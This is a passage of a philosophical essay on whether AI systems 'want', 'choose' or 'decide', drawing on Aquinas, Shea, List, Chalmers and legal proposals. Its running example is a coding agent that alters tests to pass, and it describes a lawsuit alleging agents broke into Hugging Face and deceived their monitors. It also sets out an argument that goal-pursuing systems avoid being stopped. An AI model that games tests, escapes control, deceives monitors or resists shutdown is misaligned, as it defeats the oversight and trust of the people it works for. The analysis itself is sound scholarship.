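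There is probably a sense of "wants" that covers thermostats, dogs and engineers alike, just as Cajetan granted that "body" has one definition for a man and a stone. This sense is thin because it doesn't require understanding. For Aquinas, a person who wants something has understood it as good, whereas McCarthy himself says we need not credit the thermostat with understanding the concept "too cold", since the phrase belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. An engineer who means only that her model steers towards a high score can use "wants" literally in this thin sense, but she needs further evidence if she means more than that.

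### Equivocal: a technical label

Engineers sometimes say that "wants" is just technical shorthand with no connection to human wanting. The field's definitions give this view some support. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the conditions for agency in AI research are much looser than those for human agency. A standard textbook definition from the 1990s counts something as an agent if we can view it as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors, which would include a thermostat. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers, Facal (2026) asks whether the technical and philosophical criteria for agency describe different things that share a name.

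Lawyers have found the loose sense of "want" convenient. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal form, the "A-corp", to make AI agents identifiable and liable, uses the word in a purely behaviourist sense. This allows predictions about what an AI will do without examining the system's internals. The article offers this as a reply to critics who might say that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, and that a program feels neither.

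People can use what they know about wanting in humans and animals to make predictions about an AI system, which is a problem for the view that "wants" is purely equivocal. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks but hears that a model wants a high score may guess, from what she knows about people and dogs, that it will look for another way to get one if the engineers lock the test file. A purely equivocal term would give her no reason to guess this. Physicists call one kind of quark "charmed", for example, but knowing about charming people doesn't help anyone predict what the quark will do.

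Even when "wants" is used as a technical label, its sense is related to the ordinary one. A defender of the label can stipulate that "X wants G" means that X tends to take whichever available route leads to G. The guess about the locked file then follows from the definition, without any comparison to human beings. But people and dogs also tend to take whichever route leads to what they want, so the stipulated definition is part of the ordinary one.

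"Reward" comes closer to pure equivocation. Somebody who infers that a model enjoys its reward makes much the same mistake as the student who infers that urine is an animal because it is called healthy. But the word was not chosen by chance. Researchers took it from animal training, where a reward makes a behaviour more frequent, as it also does when training a model.

If we can predict an AI model's behavior by saying what it "wants", the word is not being used in a sense unrelated to its ordinary one. But successful prediction does not show how the two senses are related. The model might have something like a desire, or it might be carrying out someone else's desire.

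### Attribution: other people's wants

A navigation app "wants" the driver to turn left because the driver wants to get to the airport. The app has no wants of its own. The sentence is true because of what the driver wants, just as food is called healthy because of what it does for the health of the animal that eats it. On this view, the wants of an AI system belong to the company that trained it or to the user who gave it a task.

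*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) states the view in Aristotle's terms. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because its makers and users have that purpose for it. The paper holds that the ends of AI systems, including maximising a reward and serving users, are extrinsic in the same way as the bed's function. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) agrees, and adds that talk of machine agency diverts attention from the organisations that build, buy and deploy the systems. It points out that even ChatGPT's unpredictability comes from random parameters that developers put in deliberately, and that operators adjust a system when it fails to serve its purpose. Such adjustment is not very strong evidence that a system has no goals of its own. People also retrain a dog that chases sheep, because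 the dog has an inclination of its own that they dislike.

Another version of the view traces an AI system's apparent wants to a much larger group of people. Pakaluk (2026), in *La superinteligencia y el Verbo*, insists that the machine is not thinking and that any reasoning it shows comes from human beings who reasoned and put their reasoning into language. One could treat wants in the same way. When a chatbot pleads not to be switched off, it may be reproducing a wish that many authors and fictional characters have expressed. This explains the plea better than it explains the altered tests, because the later stage of training directly rewarded altering the tests, whatever the model had learned from books.

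According to the philosopher Tom Cochrane, in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), whether AI agents have minds depends on whether they have their own goals. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026) summarises the philosopher Nicholas Shea's argument, published in *Mind & Language*, that they do not. Shea grants that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But he distinguishes acting for an externally imposed purpose from acting for a purpose of one's own. In living things, purposes arise in synergy with goal-directed behaviour, and he finds nothing of the kind in current AI systems. He concludes that their purposes still come from outside, even when they start pursuing goals that are not aligned with ours.

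Shea thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own without being flesh and blood, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. He says developers may choose to pursue this or avoid it, and could instead keep building increasingly powerful tools.

The altered tests are a hard case for attribution because the sentence can't describe what any person wanted. Neither the engineers nor the user wanted the model to change the tests.

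Someone who takes Shea's side can reply that a purpose may come from outside without anybody having it in mind. The training process instilled a tendency to get high scores, and changing the tests was one way of getting them. This seems right, but it changes the answer, because "wants" now refers to a tendency in the model rather than to another person's want. That tendency has an outside cause but may still be the model's own, as heaviness is the stone's own for Aquinas. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines attempts to debunk claims about the minds of language models, considers arguments from how such models came about and finds none of them conclusive.

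Shea does not rest his case on origin alone, since he allows that a machine that people built might one day have purposes of its own. His distinction may well matter for the question he raises about the welfare of AI systems, since it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a system by frustrating purposes that were never its own. It matters less for predicting what a model will do, because a purpose that came from outside can be just as persistent as one that did not.

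### Proper proportionality: something that does the work of a desire

A person's desire for coffee, together with her belief that there is some in the kitchen, leads her to go there. If the tin is empty, the desire leads her to a café instead, and it ends once she has drunk a cup. "Wants" applies to a model by proper proportionality if some state of the model is related to its actions as desire is to a person's, however little that state resembles a state of the brain.

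People already talk this way about organisations. In the interview *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman 2026), the philosopher Christian List remarks that we attribute beliefs, preferences and goals to firms and states. He helped develop the idea that such collectives are best understood as goal-directed agents. A firm that wants a larger market share has no nervous system, but its budgets and committees play somewhat the same role in its conduct as desires play in a person's. The comparison is imperfect because a firm consists of people who already have desires, and a critic can say that the firm's goals are really theirs.

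In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that we can understand language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a vocabulary that seems to suit this answer. A system has a quasi-desire for something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a thing that desires it. Chalmers leaves open whether the system also has desires in the full sense. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that most philosophers do not accept that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief, which is a reason for his caution.

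"Quasi-desire" is a univocal term rather than an analogical one, because it applies to people and machines in exactly the same sense. Whether a system has a quasi-desire depends on its behaviour, so Block's gigantic table of replies would have many. Human beings have them too, because we can interpret a hungry man's behaviour as that of someone who desires food. "Quasi-desire" is the kind of exact common term that Alston thought speakers could coin to replace an analogical one such as "remember". Someone can use it to argue from people to machines without changing the sense of a word, provided that what she says about people depends only on how they behave and not on how they feel. But she cannot learn from a model's quasi-desires whether it contains anything that functions as a desire.

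To find out whether an AI system wants something, researchers have to look inside it. The Decoder describes an earlier proposal by Chalmers, "propositional interpretability", to work out from a system's mechanisms what it believes, wants, suspects or intends. This is difficult because different attitudes can concern the same thing, as when a man believes that it is raining and wishes that it were not. A researcher who finds a pattern in a network that corresponds to rain, or to a high score, still has to discover which attitude the system has towards it, if it has any.

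*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a method for classifying an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention. The researcher lists the characteristic features and functions of each and checks which list the state satisfies. If it satisfies exactly one, that settles what it is. The paper then argues that present tools fall short even in standard cases, because of doubts about how such a state functions in the system's normal surroundings, so researchers need to study behaviour as well. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly divide the problem into internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the conditions for internal representation on several leading theories, but they are tentative about whether the models' outputs are stable enough for us to explain them as promoting goals.

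The best objection to the whole answer is that a model's apparent preferences are unstable. They may reverse when someone rewords a question, and if a user asks the model to play a pirate, it will express a pirate's wishes. It is natural to doubt that a system that changes so easily has desires at all. Shea's *Representation and Agency* shows why looking inside the model does not remove this doubt. He distinguishes outcome-directedness, a pattern in behaviour, from goal-directedness, which requires real internal representations of goals. A system could have several such representations and still act in ways that keep undoing its own progress. He argues that an agent also needs a mechanism for trading off its goals in a fairly stable way, as a guest at a buffet does when he weighs his appetite against what his friends will think of him.

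Shea treats this kind of coherence as a matter of degree and says that substantial incoherence is normal in human beings, so a model does not have to be perfectly steady to have wants. It is also unclear what needs to be steady. Chalmers argues that the quasi-agent a person talks to is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. If he is right, a pirate in one conversation and a polite assistant in another are not a single agent that keeps changing its mind. This would also answer Pakaluk, who denies that there is any "machine" that could think, because one prompt may go to a computer in Virginia and the next to one in Oregon. On Chalmers's view, the engineer should say that the agent wanted a high score during this task, which is a narrower and more easily tested claim than that the model wants high scores.

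Congdon objects that talk of quasi-desires avoids the interesting problem because it leaves out experience, and that someone must eventually decide whether the quasi-desires are real. Anyone asking whether a model can suffer must address that question. But a state that functions as a desire would keep an agent looking for ways around a locked file whether or not the agent experienced anything.

### Metaphor: as if it wanted

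A man who has drunk nothing all day is literally thirsty, while an unwatered lawn is "thirsty" only in the sense that it looks and behaves as though it needed a drink. Searle called the lawn's case "as-if intentionality". Intentionality is the philosophers' word for how beliefs and desires are about something, and Searle held that the as-if variety is not a kind of intentionality. He argued that if behaving as if one had a desire were enough for having it, everything would have a mind, including water, which runs downhill as if it were looking for the easiest way to the bottom.

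That argument is a problem for views on which any as-if description is enough, but less of one for someone who asks for evidence that behaviour adapts. Water in a dammed stream collects behind the dam and does not climb the bank to reach a lower valley on the other side. An agent that cannot edit the test file may try something that at first takes it further from success, such as writing a program to change the file's permissions. This difference shows that "wants" fits the agent better than it fits the stream, though it does not prove that the agent has a real desire.

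Edward Feser, an American philosopher in the tradition of Aquinas, gives a fuller argument in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), a reply to four researchers who claimed in *Nature* that AI already has it. He objects that they define intelligence by abilities such as mathematics and language. In his view, these abilities result from intelligence but are not what intelligence is, so a definition that mentions only them cannot distinguish real intelligence from an imitation, just as "yellowish metal" cannot distinguish gold from pyrite. He holds that intelligence itself consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another.

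Feser then argues that computers do none of this. Borrowing a distinction from Searle, he says that an algorithm responds only to the physical properties of symbols, never to their meaning. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks letters can produce much the same text as a person who has the concept. Feser compares this with stage magic. Conjurors use sleight of hand, which cannot produce real magic however well the trick works, so nobody weighs "it was only a trick" against "it was magic" as rival hypotheses. He thinks the methods of AI settle the question about computers in the same way.

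Feser writes about intelligence, but his argument also applies to wanting if Aquinas is right that only a thing with an intellect has a will. Even then, the argument does not rule out AI systems having the weaker kind of appetite that Aquinas attributed to stones.

One weakness of the comparison with conjuring is that a simulation can have the same effects as the real thing, whereas a conjuring trick does not. The woman who appears to be sawn in half is unharmed, but a program that merely simulates addition still gives the right sum, and an agent that merely simulates a desire to alter the test file still alters it. A commenter on Feser's post made a similar point, that if somebody on a stage violated the known laws of physics, the consequences would be enormous whether or not people called it magic. Another replied that the argument had always been about whether the machines understand what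 they are doing, not how impressive they could become. That is a fair defence of Feser, but it means that his conclusion gives no assurance about what the machines will do.

It is also doubtful that the methods settle the matter so easily. Nerve cells respond to the electrical and chemical properties of signals, not to their meaning, yet people understand what they say. Feser can explain this because, like Aquinas, he does not think the human intellect is material. A reader who does not already share that view will not find it "a simple and straightforward conceptual point" that a network of artificial neurons cannot understand anything.

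*Deflating Deflationism* takes a middle position, arguing that the way people ordinarily talk gives some reason to credit language models with states that can be understood in undemanding terms, such as knowledge, beliefs and desires. New evidence could overturn that reason, and the paper recommends more caution about consciousness. On this view, anyone who says that "wants" is only a metaphor has to argue for it. However, ordinary talk may be weaker evidence when companies design chatbots to sound like people.

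The metaphor answer appeals partly because people think the only alternative is to treat the machine as human. Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, describes two opposite mistakes this thought leads to. Both assume that an AI that resembles humans in some respects must resemble them in all. Some people reason that an AI won't go to great lengths over a stupid test because no human would, while others reason that "wants" must be the wrong word because the AI is not human.

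### The machine as the model for the human

An analogical term has a primary case, which for "wants" and "intelligent" is the living creature. Quiceno Osorio (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of an Inverted Analogy*, worries that people are beginning to treat the computer as the primary case instead. They suppose that the brain is what thinks and that it thinks by calculating, so a computer looks to them like a much better brain, and a human being like a slow and forgetful computer. He argues that this view leaves out everything in human intelligence that isn't calculation, including the body, emotions, relations with others and the search for truth for its own sake. He concludes that intelligence can only be personal and so cannot be artificial.

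Quiceno Osorio uses two of the five answers, without naming them, to explain why people call devices intelligent. The devices embody human ingenuity, so calling them intelligent is attribution. They also run without anyone intervening and sometimes surprise their users, which is enough like human freedom to suggest a metaphor.

The same reversal can happen with "wants", for example when somebody says that chocolate scores highly on her reward function. This is harmless as a joke, and such comparisons can even be useful in science. Neuroscientists have learned something about animal motivation by using equations from reinforcement learning to describe how dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, responds to unexpected rewards. The direction of the comparison matters less than whether people remember what it leaves out, and it is a mistake to infer that wanting involves only what the equations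 describe.

Quiceno Osorio also says we should not expect machines to get out of control and do things beyond their architecture. This does not follow from his thesis about words. The model that altered its tests did nothing beyond its architecture but still did something its makers neither intended nor expected.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two of its departments issued in 2025, criticises the assumption that "intelligence" means the same thing when said of human beings and of AI. According to the note, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, whereas the word has a functional sense when applied to AI, and a system counts as intelligent if it gives appropriate responses, however it produces them. The note says that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

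The Vatican's note clearly rejects the univocal answer for "intelligence", but it does not settle which of the other answers is right. It describes AI as imitating and simulating, which suggests metaphor, but it also says that AI's computational abilities represent a fraction of the human mind's capacities, which suggests that the machine really has part of what the word names. Elsewhere the Vatican writes, without qualifying the words, that AI can make certain choices autonomously, achieve goals and make decisions. So the note can't be cited as proof that machines have goals only metaphorically.

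The note also quotes McCarthy's early definition of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent if a human behaved that way. This defines machine intelligence by reference to human intelligence, which can itself be defined without mentioning machines. That one-way dependence is Aquinas's mark of an analogical term, so McCarthy was more cautious in his founding definition of the field than in his later view of thermostats.

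### Comparing the answers

Several of the answers can be true of the same model at once because they take "wants" to mean different things. Suppose that an agent steers reliably towards high scores, that researchers find an internal state which keeps it on course, and that it feels nothing. The agent wants a high score in McCarthy's thin sense, which applies in the same way to thermostats and people. If "wants" names whatever functions as a desire, the agent wants a high score by proper proportionality. If the word includes a felt longing, saying that the agent wants a high score is a metaphor, like McInerny's example of the mind's "light". The engineer therefore has to say what she means by "wants" before anybody can produce evidence for or against her claim.

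| Answer | What it affirms | What it denies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univocal | One definition of "wants" fits people and machines | That wanting requires anything beyond what the shared definition mentions | Systems that satisfy the definition but plainly lack something essential to wanting, as Block's table of replies seems to |
| Equivocal | "Wants" is a technical label for machines | Any connection with human or animal wanting | Correct predictions about machines that people make from what they know of creatures with wants |
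| Attribution | The wants are those of designers, users or the writers of the training text | That the system has a want of its own | A steady tendency towards an outcome that none of these people wanted |
| Proper proportionality | Something in the system does for its behaviour what desire does for ours | That wanting requires a living body or a human kind of mind | Apparent goals that change with the wording of a request, or no internal state that keeps the system on course |
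| Metaphor | The system behaves in some ways like something that wants | That the system has what "wants" properly names | An internal state that does everything the speaker means by "wants" |

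## Whether a system chooses or decides, and who answers for it

Even if the coding agent wants a high score in one of the proper senses, it may not have chosen to alter the tests. Aquinas held that a stone is inclined towards the ground but chooses nothing, and he also denied that clocks and hounds choose. Whether a system chooses or decides is therefore a separate question from whether it wants. Courts and injured people also care more about "chooses" and "decides" than about "wants", because someone who asks who decided on an act usually intends to hold that person responsible.

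### What choosing adds to wanting

Aquinas puts choice late in a sequence. A person first wants an end, such as being in Rome by Friday. If she is unsure how to get there, she deliberates, using reason to inquire into the means. The inquiry ends in a judgement, such as that the ship is faster than the road, and she chooses when her will accepts the ship. Aquinas does not think every choice requires this inquiry. A scribe, for example, does not deliberate about how to form each letter, because the rules of his art already determine this.

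The sequence presupposes that the person knows her end as an end, which means she understands that other things are for its sake and how they lead to it. This knowledge lets her compare the ship and the road before trying either and give a reason for preferring one.

People who deny that machines choose often point out that a machine's goals come from outside it. On Aquinas's account, this is weaker evidence against "chooses" than against "wants", because choice is about the means to a goal. A messenger who was given his errand can still choose his route.

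### A system that writes out its options

Many current agents work through a task in text before they act. An agent told to repair a failing program might write that it could correct the faulty function, rewrite the test or ask the user what the function is for. It might then rewrite the test after noting that the new test would pass at once, while correcting the function would take many steps and asking would cause a delay.

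This looks a lot like deliberation about means. The text contains an end, several ways of reaching it and a comparison of them by a standard, and the agent then takes the option that comes out best. If the text also helps to produce the action, it relates to the agent's action roughly as a person's deliberation relates to that person's action, and "chooses" would apply by proper proportionality. The case is stronger than the hound's because anyone can read the agent's comparison of its options. Aquinas credited the hound's reasoning to God because nobody could find it in the hound.

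The text may not produce the action. Other processes in the network may have already settled it, just as a minister may have made a decision on quite different grounds from the excellent reasons a press secretary gives for it. Researchers can check by changing the text. If they replace the sentence that favours rewriting the test with one that favours asking the user, and the agent rewrites the test anyway, then the written comparison did not lead to the action, although a hidden process may have.

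It is harder to say whether the agent knows its end as an end. It may write, correctly, that the tests exist to show whether the code works and that rewriting them would defeat the purpose. If knowing an end as an end is being able to relate means to it, this is good evidence that the agent has such knowledge, especially if it does the same in tasks unlike those in its training. Feser would presumably answer, as he does about intelligence, that the program responds to the shapes of words, not their meaning, and so has not compared anything. More examples of clever planning are unlikely to persuade him, since he already accepts that the imitation can be very good. The two sides agree about what the agent does, so their dispute is over what "knowing" means.

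### Francis on choices and decisions

In *An exciting and fearsome tool*, his address to G7 leaders on 14 June, Pope Francis (2024) applied the word "choice" to machines but reserved "decision" for human beings. A machine, he said, makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. Human beings also choose, but in their hearts they can also decide, which requires practical evaluation. He connected this with *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. For Aquinas, choosing already requires reason and will, so his "choice" is closer to Francis's "decision".

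Francis called AI above all a tool, but an unusual one that does more than carry out instructions. A person holding a knife controls it, while an AI system can adapt to its task and, if people design it to, make choices independently of them to reach the intended goal. He also expected that neither users nor programmers would fully control whether advanced systems are put to good use.

One of Francis's examples is a program that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. It uses data such as the type of offence, ethnic origin and credit rating to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. The judge signs the order, but Francis warned that this practice can in effect leave the final decision about a person's future to a machine.

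As the example shows, to "decide" a matter can mean to settle it, as a coin toss decides which team kicks off, or to settle it by weighing reasons. A judge who always follows the score has let the program settle the matter, whether or not the program weighed anything. Francis can therefore hold that only human beings can decide and still have reason to insist that machines must not, because he can object to letting a machine's output settle a question of life or liberty when nobody has weighed the reasons. An even weaker sense of choosing is enough for his demand that no machine should ever "choose to take the life of a human being". An autonomous weapon that selects one target out of several has made a technical choice, so the ban covers it.

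Francis gave no test for telling a technical choice from a decision, and an agent that writes out considerations for and against an option looks like a borderline case by his own description. He could say that such text only resembles an evaluation, but he would then need a reason that does not depend on how the text reads or on what the agent does next.

### Intentional agents or complex tools

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) thinks that "choose" may apply to machines without the qualifier "technical". He starts from what judges look for when they distinguish a premeditated crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and arrives at three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs, desires or similar states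 must control what it does.

List spells out the last condition with two tests. A mental state counts as the cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. When List raises his arm to vote "yes" in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" passes both tests. The exact state of his brain at that moment fails the first, because he would still have raised his arm if slightly different neurons had fired. For a machine, the question is whether its actions vary in the same way with its goals and representations, or whether the only good explanation is at the level of the algorithm.

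The second condition seems to exclude computers, since a deterministic program has only one possible next step. But List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. A full description of a system's beliefs, goals and options fits many different circuit states, which may lead to different actions. More than one action is therefore possible at that level, even if each circuit state allows only one. The same would be true of people if human brains turned out to be deterministic. List also denies that a free choice has to be unpredictable. His friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink.

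This freedom is more modest than the power Aquinas describes to take or leave any particular good, but it may be enough to justify using the word "choose". When people say that an agent could have asked the user instead of rewriting the test, they are normally not making a claim about physics. They mean that asking was among its options and that it would have asked if its goals or beliefs had been different.

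List would attribute choice to a system only where explaining it without talk of agency is no longer practicable. He therefore excludes a thermostat, which "chooses" between heating and not heating, and a chess computer, which picks the best of the permitted moves, because we can explain both at least as well without such talk. One objection is that a better method of reading neural networks could then turn a system that chooses into one that doesn't, without changing anything in it. List replies that a successful explanation in terms of agency is evidence of agency, not what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. The new method would therefore change only our evidence. That seems right, but it makes the chess computer harder to exclude. It has options, evaluates them and selects one, and List concedes in a note that an explanation that still mentions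 the goal the computer maximises may not have eliminated choice at all.

He argues only that nothing rules out a current system meeting all three conditions, not that any does. He also leaves consciousness out of the definition. He doesn't see it as a problem that many systems act only when prompted, since a hibernating animal is also an agent whose agency is dormant part of the time.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* reaches the opposite conclusion, using a longer list of requirements. It holds that to act or decide, a system needs its own intention, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and responsibility. It finds that AI systems are complex tools with no agency in any meaningful sense. It applies the same reasoning to "autonomous" cars and suggests calling them automated, because their goals and rules come from outside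 and the cars are flexible only in how they pursue them.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "decide". If one writer includes consciousness in it and the other leaves it out, both can be right about the same machine. But they also disagree about whether these systems have internal representations, which is a question of fact, and there the evidence favours List. *AI Narrative Breakdown* says that such representations are entirely absent. List cites experiments from 2023 in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found single neurons in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened, even when the wording of the prompt changed. These findings do not show that the models decide anything, but they remove one reason for denying it.

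Making responsibility part of what "decide" means is also awkward. It becomes circular to argue that a machine bears no responsibility because it decides nothing, since showing that it decides nothing would first require showing that it bears no responsibility.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* argues that whatever an AI system does is mainly the result of design decisions, so people did the deciding. *How to Count AIs* gives a counterexample in which a user asks an agent to organise a poetry reading, and the agent settles the venue, the guest list and what to do when two dates clash. No human settled these details or looked at them, and the article concludes that the simplest description is that the AI decided.

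Both arguments claim slightly too much. A parliament that sets up a lottery has decided to hold one, but not who will win. Similarly, engineers decided to build a system that picks venues, but no person decided on this venue, so the particular pick can't be attributed to a person. But nobody thinks the drum of numbered balls decided on the lottery winner, except in the sense that a coin toss decides who kicks off. So the lack of a human decider is not enough to make the machine a decider. The agent differs from the drum because its pick depends on considerations. For example, it may drop the venue with the steep stairs if it learns that one of the poets uses a wheelchair.

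### What the verdict settles about blame

If "the system decided" is true only by attribution or metaphor, then any blame for the result falls on people. Those people could include the company that trained the model, the company that deployed it, if different, and the user who gave it the task. There may also be nobody at fault, because some harm is an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

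Even if a system did choose in a proper sense, that would not excuse its developer, just as the fact that a dog is not a machine does not excuse its owner when it bites. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will without that capacity. Where two parties are both fully responsible, the law can hold both to account, as it sometimes does with an employee and the firm that carelessly hired him.

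Some critics fear that saying "the AI decided" will excuse companies from responsibility. The writer Eryk Salvaggio, for example, complains that talk of a system's intentions hides human decisions. These critics are right that people may hear the sentence as an excuse, but it doesn't follow that the sentence is false.

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, raised the same fear about the law when he spoke on 30 October to scientists and others at a meeting on the future of AI. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and quoted his own encyclical, which says that they have no experience, no body, no joy or pain, and no knowledge from within of what love, work or responsibility means. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, as some propose, "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who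 suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity" (English text quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

The first of these two arguments is about what machines are. It does not by itself settle the legal question, because the law has treated companies as persons for centuries, though they have no body, joy or pain either. The second is about what would happen to victims, who might struggle to get compensation from a machine as they can from a shell company. It would still apply even if machines turned out to have experiences. Leo XIV also asked for human control over decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He required that control to be effective and informed, which rules out a judge merely signing what a program recommends.

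### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a cyberattack in July, in which agents running on the company's experimental models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It dismisses the idea of "rogue" systems as science fiction and says the attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

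The same complaint, though, also describes the agents as acting. It says that they launched the attack and coordinated their actions, and that the models often take deceptive and adversarial steps to complete their tasks. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a passage from the suit saying that the models also cheat and try to deceive the people or programs that monitor them. *AI Narrative Breakdown* holds that a system with no knowledge of the truth can neither lie nor con, so it would object to this wording, but it too would direct the claim at the company.

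The verbs do not weaken the state's case. The more reliably the models tend to break out and deceive, and the better OpenAI knew it, the less excuse the company had for weak safeguards. Similarly, a zoo that knows its tiger is aggressive has less excuse for a low fence. The state does not have to show whether the agents decided anything in Aquinas's sense.

The two legal grounds fit this approach because they concern the company's conduct. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. It seeks court orders to end the practices, the surrender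 of any profits from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI disputes the framing. Its spokesman told Boone that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

### Liability for the agents themselves

The lawsuit fits a case in which one company trained the models, ran the test and controlled the environment. *How to Count AIs* is about cases where no one is in that position. The user may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, or may have taken every reasonable care. The article draws an analogy with a shop worker who goes on a killing spree. Holding the employer liable can be useful, but a legal system that could punish only the employer would be perverse, because the worker knows his own plans and can easily prevent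 the killings by not committing them.

The article's remedy is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and an act would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. Every such act would then be traceable to an identifiable human owner. The agents would also have a reason to behave, because damages would come out of the money and computing power they need for their own goals. The law would eventually require AI agents to use such companies for significant dealings with the public.

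A penalty can deter an agent that does not feel the loss, which is why the article can use "want" in a purely behaviourist sense. But the penalty must fall on whatever has the goals. In the article's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. Copies of a model raise the same difficulty, since shutting down one copy may not deter a thousand others that pursue the same goal.

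The A-corp is a counterexample to the idea that only a being that decides in the full human sense can answer for what it does. To "answer for" something can mean to deserve blame for it, to pay for it, or to be the one whom a penalty is meant to deter. The A-corp would answer in the last two senses without deserving blame. Whether the deterrence would work is an empirical question. For sceptics, the article cites an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. That is some evidence that models respond to penalties described to them, but weaker evidence of how an agent would behave in the middle of a long task if it believed nobody would trace the harm.

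The scheme partly answers Leo XIV, because each A-corp has a named human owner. But the article would make owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented. In other cases, the victim could claim only the A-corp's assets. A business partner can check those assets beforehand and refuse to deal with the A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by a car that an AI agent drives has no such opportunity.

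## Whether the argument for danger depends on the sense of "goal"

Penalties and lawsuits deal with harm after it has happened, but people who fear loss of control worry that nobody will be able to stop a system before then. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports a popular version of their argument from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton says that AI systems' main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that even without a bad actor a system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A critic who takes "goal", "concern" and "want" as figures of speech may conclude that the danger is not real.

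### The argument as a syllogism

A modest version of the argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Whatever pursues a goal, and can foresee that being stopped would defeat it, tends to avoid being stopped.
2. This system pursues a goal and can foresee that being stopped would defeat it.
3. So this system tends to avoid being stopped.

Most versions of the argument include this step, though getting from it to a catastrophe requires further premises about what the system can do and whom it would harm.

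A valid syllogism has three terms, which here are "this system", "tends to avoid being stopped" and the middle term about pursuing a goal and foreseeing a stop. If "goal" has different meanings in the two premises, there are four terms and the conclusion does not follow. Critics have made this charge about the word "intelligence" in the same debate. They say that the case for expecting superintelligence relies on general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the case for fearing it relies only on skill at reaching whatever goals one has.

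The reasons for believing the first premise help show what "goal" means in it. Suppose a woman with a plane to catch hears that the road to the airport will close at noon, and leaves an hour early. She wants to catch the plane and foresees that the closure would stop her, and that is enough to explain why she leaves early. Her case is better evidence than the fact that people usually resist someone who is trying to kill them, because they would do that out of fear of dying, whatever they were planning. The first premise generalises from cases like hers. It includes the word "tends" because people have several goals at once. The woman, for example, would still pull over for an ambulance.

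Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises the broader thesis that systems with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and staying in operation. Arepo, who disclaims expertise in the field, argues that this thesis has never been clearly defined and probably can't be, and that on its best reading it predicts AI behaviour poorly. That may well be right about sweeping predictions for arbitrary goals. The premise above is narrower, since it covers only systems that can foresee that being stopped would defeat their goal.

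### Running it under each sense

The argument fails most plainly if "goal" changes meaning between the premises. Suppose a program for running AI agents has a box labelled "goal", into which the user types a sentence, but a bug prevents the program from ever reading it. Someone might still say that an agent "has a goal" whenever the box isn't empty. In that sense the second premise could be true, but the first would be absurd, because the text in the box would have no effect on what the agent does.

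Under attribution, the argument's conclusion is true of the user, although its second premise is about the system. The navigation app's "goal" is the driver's wish to reach the airport. When the battery runs low, she plugs in the phone because she foresees that she will otherwise get lost. The app does nothing to keep itself charged. Hinton's version also starts from goals that people give to a system, but he assumes that the instruction creates a tendency in the system to achieve them. If it does, the second premise can refer to that tendency, and it no longer matters whose purpose the system serves.

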